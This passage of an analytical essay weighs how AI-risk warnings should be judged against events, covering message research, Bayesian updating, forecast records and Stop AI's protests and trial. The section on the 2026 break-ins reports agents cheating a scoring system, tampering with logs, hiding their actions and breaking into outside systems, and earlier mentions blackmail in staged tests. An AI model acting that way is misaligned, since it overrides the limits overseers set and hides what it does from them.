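People also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had known only a little. Some of that confidence was probably unjustified, because an hour's event can teach a newcomer a lot but can't settle questions on which researchers have disagreed for years. The audience had chosen to attend, half of them are missing from the results, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Two experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to show a trend.

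*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned a larger sample of 815 Americans to read different articles about AI. Most read neutral articles, and half of this group saw versions that described AI systems in human terms, for example by saying that they "think". This wording had little or no effect on their opinions. Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers, included to check that a single reading could change opinions, and their views changed substantially. Campaigners can therefore probably avoid describing AI in human terms without losing much persuasive force. The researchers measured opinions straight after the reading and did not compare an exaggerated warning with a careful one.

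Other researchers have asked which dangers to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

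Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Their method ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. They did not measure whether anyone believed the messages or acted on them. Wording can also matter as much as theme, since one unpopular message about AI therapy pulled down the average for mental health. Leahy and Alfour would presumably call the strategy dishonest if the campaigners never mentioned their main reason for wanting the rules.

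The newest test suggests that campaigners can mention catastrophic risk. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had groups of conservatives and liberals rate messages about AI as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), both sides supported six specific measures, such as incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The July script included warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced these with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

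The improvement may not all be due to the break-in, because Engagious also made other changes to the script between the rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. It also reports no sample sizes. Still, the listeners responded better to something that had happened than to the opinions of famous people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to be both honest and effective. A campaigner who tells the story should include that nobody was hurt and that the agents were trying to raise a test score. Those details make the story less like the films that participants kept mentioning, and help listeners judge how far such an incident is from extinction.

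## What happens when predictions meet events

The Hugging Face break-in impressed Engagious's listeners more than warnings from famous people did. How much it should have impressed them depends on how likely such a break-in would have been if AI were not very dangerous. The break-in is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe if careless testing would have led to a break-in sooner or later anyway, but strong evidence if that would hardly ever happen unless something were badly wrong with the models.

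### How far one event should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, puts numbers on this comparison. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the danger is real ÷ its probability if the danger is not real).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, then sees an incident that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Suppose instead that a quiet year passes, and that such a year is 98% as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds fall to 0.98:9, a probability of about 9.8%. Lowering the probability to 5% would take 37 such years in a row.

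The same assumptions can justify a large rise in belief after an incident and a small fall after a quiet year. If the yearly chance of an incident is 4% when the danger is real and 2% when it isn't, an incident doubles the odds that the danger is real, and a quiet year multiplies them by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. A believer should expect many small falls in confidence and an occasional large rise. A quiet year counts more heavily against a campaigner who says that incidents are likely every year. If the yearly chance is 80% with the danger and 40% without it, one quiet year should lower her belief in the danger from 10% to 3.6%.

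Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, by Scott Alexander, describes a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable because nobody knew the fatal dose. If a doctor's theory that each dose has a 2% chance of being fatal and a theory of no danger start at 50% each, three safe doses lower the probability of her theory only to about 48.5%. A doctor who had said 98% should lose nearly all credibility after the first safe dose.

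Alexander limits the argument to dangers that must arrive eventually and become more likely over time. He excludes predictions, repeated before every election, that one party will abolish democracy, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election. Most people would accept that AI will eventually be able to do great harm, but they are less likely to accept that it must eventually become uncontrollable. A sceptic who denies this can treat repeated warnings about loss of control more like the election predictions.

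### Whether the claim can fail

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI motives is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. A year without a catastrophe can't seriously damage such a theory. The critics want it to make predictions about today's systems that could turn out false, and they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

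Yudkowsky and Soares give AI models' friendly behaviour little weight as evidence because companies train the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any evidence this way. They argue that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without some specific sign of it.

In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky and Soares are claiming that a weak system is almost as likely to be friendly if its successors will be dangerous as if they won't. That could be true, since a real danger may give few early signs. But they also cite early signs as support for their view, including blackmail in staged tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human faults, so they are poor evidence of alien motives.

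When a company has trained a model to behave well, misbehaviour can fairly count for more than good behaviour. An employee's complaint about the boss is similarly more revealing than praise, because employees have a reason to give praise anyway. But if a campaigner would raise her estimate of the risk when a model breaks a rule, she should lower it at least slightly when the model could have broken the rule and didn't.

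Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist people and systems too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems could pass through a similar middle stage in which people find and fix problems. On this view, some alarming incidents are to be expected along the way. Those incidents would fit both theories, so the test between the theories would be whether the fixes keep working as models improve.

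### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in AbuAssar, *OpenAI's GPT-2*). It released a much smaller model as an experiment in responsible disclosure. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size version. Researchers working with OpenAI had also found that synthetic text could convince people. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* made the full model public, partly to help others detect text it generated.

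OpenAI was right that systems like GPT-2 could produce persuasive text, but the disaster suggested by the phrase "too dangerous to release" never came. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later joined Anthropic, compares this to financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. *GPT2 five years on* reproduces another passage, in which Clark recommends a few policies that are good in all futures over a "confident bet" on one future, and warns that governments are reluctant to give back power. OpenAI's caution delayed the release of one model by only about nine months, so it could be sensible without a high probability of misuse.

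The 2023 pause letter is harder to grade because it gave no probability or date for the dangers it raised, which ranged from propaganda to losing control of civilisation. Developers went on to build much stronger systems than GPT-4, and civilisation survived. This counts against anyone who expected those systems to be catastrophic, but most of the signers who answered Struckman and Kupiec's questions did not. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, still thinks the letter came too early.

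A request for caution implies that a risk is worth avoiding, so it can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. But the fears in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter are so broad that almost any harm from AI could seem to confirm them. By 2025 the institute was asking for a prohibition on superintelligence instead of a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which looks like a tacit admission that its earlier threshold was too low.

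### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* was much more specific. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that added detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

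Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which the two men thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental tasks.

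| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2021 the two forecasters' predictions were 31 years apart, and by January 2026 they were about four years apart. Both forecasters had seen the same progress, but they had also been working together, so their later forecasts were not independent.

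Newspapers treated the later dates as a failed prediction. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The forecasters objected that they had never been confident about 2027, and that reporters had compared their earlier most likely year with a new median. When a forecast includes a long tail of late dates, the median falls later than the most likely year, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics. The complaint was fair, but the forecasters had put 2027 in the title when Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

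In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group had expected a score of 85% on a test of software tasks by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. It had predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The race between American companies was closer than in the AI 2027 scenario. The group also acknowledged an error in a graph it had circulated, which the blogger titotal had raised.

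In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer again, shifting Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It conceded that China had not concentrated its AI companies into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and that its biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

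These revisions in both directions are a good sign, because forecasters who follow the evidence should not know in advance which way their next revision will go. The August update also made all the forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as technically feasible. This helps legislators who want to know what happens if they do nothing, but if companies slow down, a late arrival will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

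Lifland's policy position has changed less than the dates he forecasts. On 1 December he still wanted a pause as soon as possible. He can consistently hold that position despite the new dates if, as he believes, making superintelligence safe takes many years, because 2030 and 2035 may then both be too soon. Someone who thinks two more years of research would be enough should care a great deal about whether the date is 2030 or 2035.

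### Help with biological weapons

Researchers have tested in a laboratory the common warning that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Models were already scoring higher than experts on written virology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether beginners could use that knowledge to get results in the laboratory.

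Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

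Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest planning work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

More people succeeded with AI than without it at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI increased success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

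By a rough calculation, the trial's core results are about 40% as likely if AI doubles a beginner's chance of success as if it makes no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to a little under 30%. There were too few successes in either group to justify a larger change, but the results do make a tenfold increase on these tasks very hard to believe.

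The trial's result was a setback for the claim that high test scores already meant AI could give novices dangerous help. The trial tested models from mid-2025 with untrained people, so it doesn't show how much AI helps a biology graduate or what later models can do. Six days before the trial report's date, the AI Futures Project had graded its own bioweapons forecast as on track, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to raise their risk levels. But a company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger hasn't shown that the danger exists. Forecasters who count such precautions as fulfilled predictions are partly measuring other people's worry.

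### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 moved opinion the other way. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents' main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, following related activity that dated back to May. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat throughout the test, then cooperated for days to make the scoring system accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs. Defense One (2026) adds that agents disguised their actions and sacrificed themselves for the effort.

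Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

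In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the OpenAI case a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Amodei likewise thinks it is a mistake to treat the case as one company's failure.

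A less alarming interpretation is that companies asked models to hack and then failed to contain them. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* points out that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking, and the agents were pursuing a narrow goal. Even Amodei concedes that the agents did little damage.

Bad test design explains how the agents were able to do what they did, but not why they hid it. The OpenAI case is therefore better evidence of misalignment than Anthropic's four, in which a false assurance from the company explains some of the behaviour. Yet Barnett and colleagues would also have expected an agent to cheat to raise its score. In 2025 they named this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks, while denying that it leads to extinction.

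The two readings therefore amount to different likelihood ratios. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe and considers the OpenAI case ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't should move to 53%. Someone who considers it only 1.2 times as likely should move to just under 12%. The evidence is now overwhelming for the narrower claim that agents will sometimes deceive people and break into other companies to do well on a task, because agents have done both.

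Counting related incidents as independent evidence can exaggerate their weight. If OpenAI's case and Anthropic's four each independently doubled the odds, a belief of 10% would rise to 78%. But the five cases came from similar tests of similar models over one summer, and a single fault in how companies train or contain agents could account for several of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. A reader who had taken those into account would have learned less in July about whether agents break rules than about the scale on which they can cooperate to do it.

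### Crying wolf

Before these incidents, people often accused campaigners of crying wolf. In the fable the boy lies, but Katja Grace observes in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that people now use the phrase for anyone who sincerely warns of a danger that doesn't arrive. She thinks this makes worried people afraid to speak. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, then responding to up to 99 false alarms is worthwhile to prevent one attack.

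Someone who warns of a 10% chance of disaster expects nothing to happen nine times in ten. After ten separate warnings of this kind, there is still a 35% chance that none has come true. The chance falls to 4% after thirty, so if none of those has come true, listeners should suspect that the figures were too high. People can cite these odds in their defence only if they said 10% at the time, not if they predicted disaster without qualification. Grace, who doesn't want to excuse endless alarms, wants people to collect and score a warner's predictions.

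A reader of her essay pointed out that a shepherd's neighbours have less to lose than he does. The shepherd may think a twentieth false alarm is worthwhile, but his neighbours may not, and then nobody comes for the twenty-first. A campaigner who thinks AI threatens everyone faces the same problem with legislators who give that danger less weight.

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when the New Year passed uneventfully, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. Campaigners can't defend the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development this way, because developers did not pause.

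Research on tornado warnings is mixed on whether false alarms destroy trust. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found more deaths and injuries in regions where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action.

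One of the two studies measured casualties, and the other relied on people's own accounts of what they do, but people may not behave in a storm as they say they will. Repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond to a siren. In the American town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus that after many false alarms she would wait to find out whether the next one was real.

How people phrase and explain a warning may matter as much as how often it fails. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness by agencies can reduce scepticism. In the experiments in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people who saw the probability of a tornado understood the danger better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the outline of the warning area. This supports campaigners who state a 10%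 risk as 10%. The comparison is limited because people in tornado country learn within the hour whether a warning was right, and nobody has had that experience with extinction warnings.

### What a fair record would contain

Sceptics' predictions need checking against events as much as campaigners' do. Superforecasters, for instance, had thought AI very unlikely to win the gold medal in mathematics that it won in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecast, made with 80% confidence, that AI would be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. It judges that AI can already do so, since Claude models had finished two Pokémon games by June. Forecasters can also err in both directions at once. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, they overestimated AI's scores on software tasks but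 predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

A fair record would give each prediction's original wording, date, probability, deadline and any conditions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is unusually open, but the 48% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, since anyone could score 100% by predicting only what is already certain.

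The record should also include what evidence would change each grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would reverse each judgement. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a deadline that falls between March and September 2027. The wording will make this warning hard to grade, because a swarm might have the ability and never use it.

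Some predictions are never tested. Zoe Lofgren expected SB 1047 to discourage companies from releasing open models, but Newsom vetoed the bill. A fair record would list her forecast as untested, and would do the same for a campaigner's claim that the bill would have prevented an accident.

The most useful predictions to record are those on which the two sides disagree and which can be checked before any catastrophe. Suppose a campaigner gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will break into another company during ordinary work, not a test, while a sceptic gives 10%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour the campaigner by six to one. If it doesn't, the observer should favour the sceptic by nine to four. The result would be evidence of how well each understands today's agents, but, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it might be of little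 help in judging whose view of extinction is right.

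## Civil disobedience and the plea of necessity

People who think disaster is near may not want to wait for their predictions to be tested. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. One of the protesters, a retired college teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, later said that the group believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. She asked what other people would do if they believed that.

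Stop AI's members planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. Unlike most campaigners, who use urgency to argue for changing the law, these defendants used it to justify breaking the law.

### What a defendant has to prove

California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires the defendant to prove that each of several elements is more likely than not true, including that she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

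| Element | Uncertainty that affects it | How an AI defendant stands |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm | How soon dangerous AI will arrive, and whether it will act against people | Weak if the danger is years away |
| She had no adequate lawful alternative | How much time is left to persuade legislators | Weak while legislators are still listening |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | How bad a catastrophe would be | Strong, since a blocked door does little harm |
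| She actually believed that the act was necessary | None | Strong, since she risked jail for it |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Whether a blockade reduces the risk at all | Very weak |

In the expected-loss argument, an enormous loss can make up for a low probability or a policy that achieves little. But the elements of a necessity defense are separate, so a defendant who proves that extinction would be worse than trespass has proved only one of them.

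Kaufmyn may not need to show that extinction is more likely than not. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A 20% chance that a building will explode tonight is an emergency, and a neighbour who breaks a window to get people out shouldn't have to prove that the building would probably have exploded. But the neighbour has minutes to act, while Kaufmyn spoke of one to three years, in which people can still lobby, sue and vote.

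Connor Leahy, now the US executive director of ControlAI, appeared on the programme that broadcast Kaufmyn's statement from jail. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he said that most people he meets in Congress have not heard about the danger and are often very concerned when they do. He thought the best thing citizens could do was contact their lawmakers. If he is right, campaigners had hardly begun to use the lawful alternatives. Kaufmyn could answer that Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five months before her sit-in at OpenAI's door, and that she did not expect there to be enough time to try many more bills.

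The hardest thing to show is that the blockade was necessary. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser of an earlier blockade called that blockade a way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract public attention. The organiser wrote that actually stopping AI development would require many communities acting together. The February blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it could have reduced the risk only by changing people's minds. A court may doubt that a blockade was necessary for that.

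### The trial

Stop AI had blocked OpenAI's entrance or the road outside on three days in September and October 2024. The group announced that its co-founders Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would go on trial for the blockades in January 2025 and plead necessity. Courts postponed the case, and the two men joined the February protest in the meantime.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports that police officers then told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the officers issued citations and cut the chains. Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

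Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted blocking the doors. At the start of her trial, she said her lawyer would argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence had subpoenaed Sam Altman, serving him on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena but heard expert testimony from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

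Another court was less willing to hear about extinction. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its promises to remain a non-profit, he also called Russell as a witness, at $5,000 an hour. The judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, according to ABC News, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that she kept extinction scenarios out of the testimony. OpenAI could have broken its promises whether or not AI is dangerous, but the danger is part of the defence in a plea of necessity, which gives protesters a reason to go to trial even when they expect to lose.

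In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four charges. Her lawyer told reporters that the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and probably the first person anywhere to go to jail for protesting against AI development.

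The Israeli news site ynet (2026) wrote that the jury was not persuaded her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests the jurors heard the argument. Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions whether the judge instructed them to consider necessity. If he did, they could have accepted everything Russell told them and still convicted her because she could have lobbied instead.

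Stop AI had said that, for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction. The verdict does not show what the jurors thought about that threat. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but none of the four charges required the jury to find that anyone had been in danger, so the verdict does not clearly support her claim.

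### Climate protesters in court

Climate protesters have also pleaded necessity for years, with better evidence of harm. Judges have often accepted that global warming is serious but refused the defence for other reasons.

In 2016 a judge in Washington State let five people who had blocked an oil train present expert evidence, then told the jury not to consider necessity because the defendants had not shown that they lacked lawful alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespass. Three years later a Washington appeals court overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury. Ward had campaigned lawfully for decades and said those efforts had failed. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court, ruling on a pastor who had blocked trains, held that a history of futile attempts can show that a lawful alternative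 is not reasonable.

A defendant in an AI protest case would find that history hard to match. Stop AI blocked OpenAI's offices in the year the group was founded, while SB 1047 was still awaiting the governor's decision. A campaigner arrested in 2027 could list more failed attempts, but several new laws would count against her.

Protesters have occasionally won with a necessity defense. In 2018 a Massachusetts judge found 13 people who had obstructed a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so the defendants no longer faced a jury or a criminal record. A federal appeals court was much stricter in 1991, in a case about a protest at a tax office against US policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against a different policy, since protesters can always ask Congress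 to change that policy. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but its reasoning fits people who trespass to protest against AI.

California juries have also rejected the necessity plea from activists for other causes. The animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung used it after taking 70 ducks and chickens from two Sonoma County farms. Plant Based News reports that a jury convicted him of conspiracy and trespass, and that he received 90 days in jail.

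English protesters have relied on related defences. In 2008 a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a power station's chimney, after they argued that they were protecting other property from climate change. The law has since narrowed. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that protesters who claim that an owner would have consented to the damage cannot use evidence about climate change to show it. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), a judge in Oxford barred two supporters who had sprayed a university building orange from using that defence or arguing that convicting them would disproportionately restrict protest. They received suspended sentences in September 2026.

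Two months later a London jury cleared five climate protesters of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026). The group called the acquittal a "victory for common sense". English juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so it is as hard to interpret as Kaufmyn's conviction.

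### Hunger strikes

Refusing food is not a crime, so a hunger striker needs no legal defence. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to AI development. After 30 days he had received no reply, and he ended the strike because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

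Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi asked for less: a public statement from the company's chief, Demis Hassabis, that DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet continued for longer.

The strikers said the situation was an emergency in which ordinary behaviour was no longer appropriate. Reichstadter, who had left two teenage children in Miami to campaign in California, later said that companies were pushing humanity towards a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is". He concluded that everyone who understands the threat has a duty to take non-violent direct action at once. He acknowledges the uncertainty, but his premise doesn't support so broad a duty. If nobody knows how close the edge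 is, a person might reasonably spend years building a political majority instead.

A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, since few people would starve for a month for something they didn't believe, but it gives no evidence about AI. It also pressures company executives to respond to the striker's health, whatever they think of the argument.

### Existential threats and normal rules

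In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that someone who calls something an existential threat is claiming the right to use emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. They called this securitization. The speaker must present a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a species, and the attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim.

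The theory concerns what people would be allowed to do if others believed in the threat, not whether the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and governments have to give reasons.

By this standard, most AI campaigners have not asked to set the normal rules aside. A petition for a treaty is ordinary politics even if it mentions extinction. Leahy wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", but through legislation. Stop AI's plea of necessity fits the theory much better, because the defendants asked a jury to excuse them from rules that bind everyone else. But Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences. Political philosophers such as John Rawls regarded that willingness as a sign of respect for the law, and it distinguishes civil disobedience from an attempt to escape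 the law.

Governments can use emergency powers with far greater effect. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest training runs. The order's stated concerns included models that might evade human control. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order only required developers to provide information, but it shows that a president can apply an emergency law to AI without a new vote in Congress.

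Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in *Time* magazine in March 2023, writing that countries enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant force used by states under an international agreement, not by individuals. States do sometimes enforce treaties by force, but an airstrike could start a war, so whoever orders one would need much better evidence than a campaigner needs to justify a slogan.

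### Violence and the reasons against it

Critics worry that people who hear that companies are about to kill everyone will conclude that violence is self-defence. Some campaigners use language that suggests self-defence. The AI researcher David Krueger, who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, called for non-violent action at a press conference outside City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court, but he also said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

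In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that authorities believed came from Kirchner. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that staff were told to remove their badges as they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. The next day Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. Kirchner said he was no longer associated with the group, and then disappeared. The claims against him remain allegations. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes how both main protest groups had to answer questions after an attack on Sam Altman in spring 2026.

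Almost everyone who hears talk of extinction does nothing violent, so such cases don't show how often it leads to violence. But campaigners now reach very large audiences. If, hypothetically, one listener in a million became dangerous, a video with 1.6 million views would produce one or two such people. A group can't prevent that by screening its members, but it can consistently say that violence is wrong and offer frightened people something lawful to do.

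In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), Stop AI's interim leader called it a "nonviolent activist group", and its public warning about its co-founder suggests that it takes nonviolence seriously. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Yudkowsky has argued that violence by individuals would not work, because other developers would carry on and only governments acting together could stop them all. In the expected-loss formula, an attack that leaves the risk unchanged prevents no loss, however many lives are at stake, and one that discredits the movement makes matters worse.

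That argument depends on predicting the effects of violence, so a desperate person might think that one particular attack would be the exception. A rule against harming people is safer if it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. There is also some historical evidence that non-violence works better. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But most of those campaigns tried to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, which is very different from passing a treaty on AI.

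### Whether radical protest helps moderates

A blockade might still be useful if it makes other campaigners look reasonable. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. A blockade can also be harmful if the public blames the whole movement for what its most disruptive members do.

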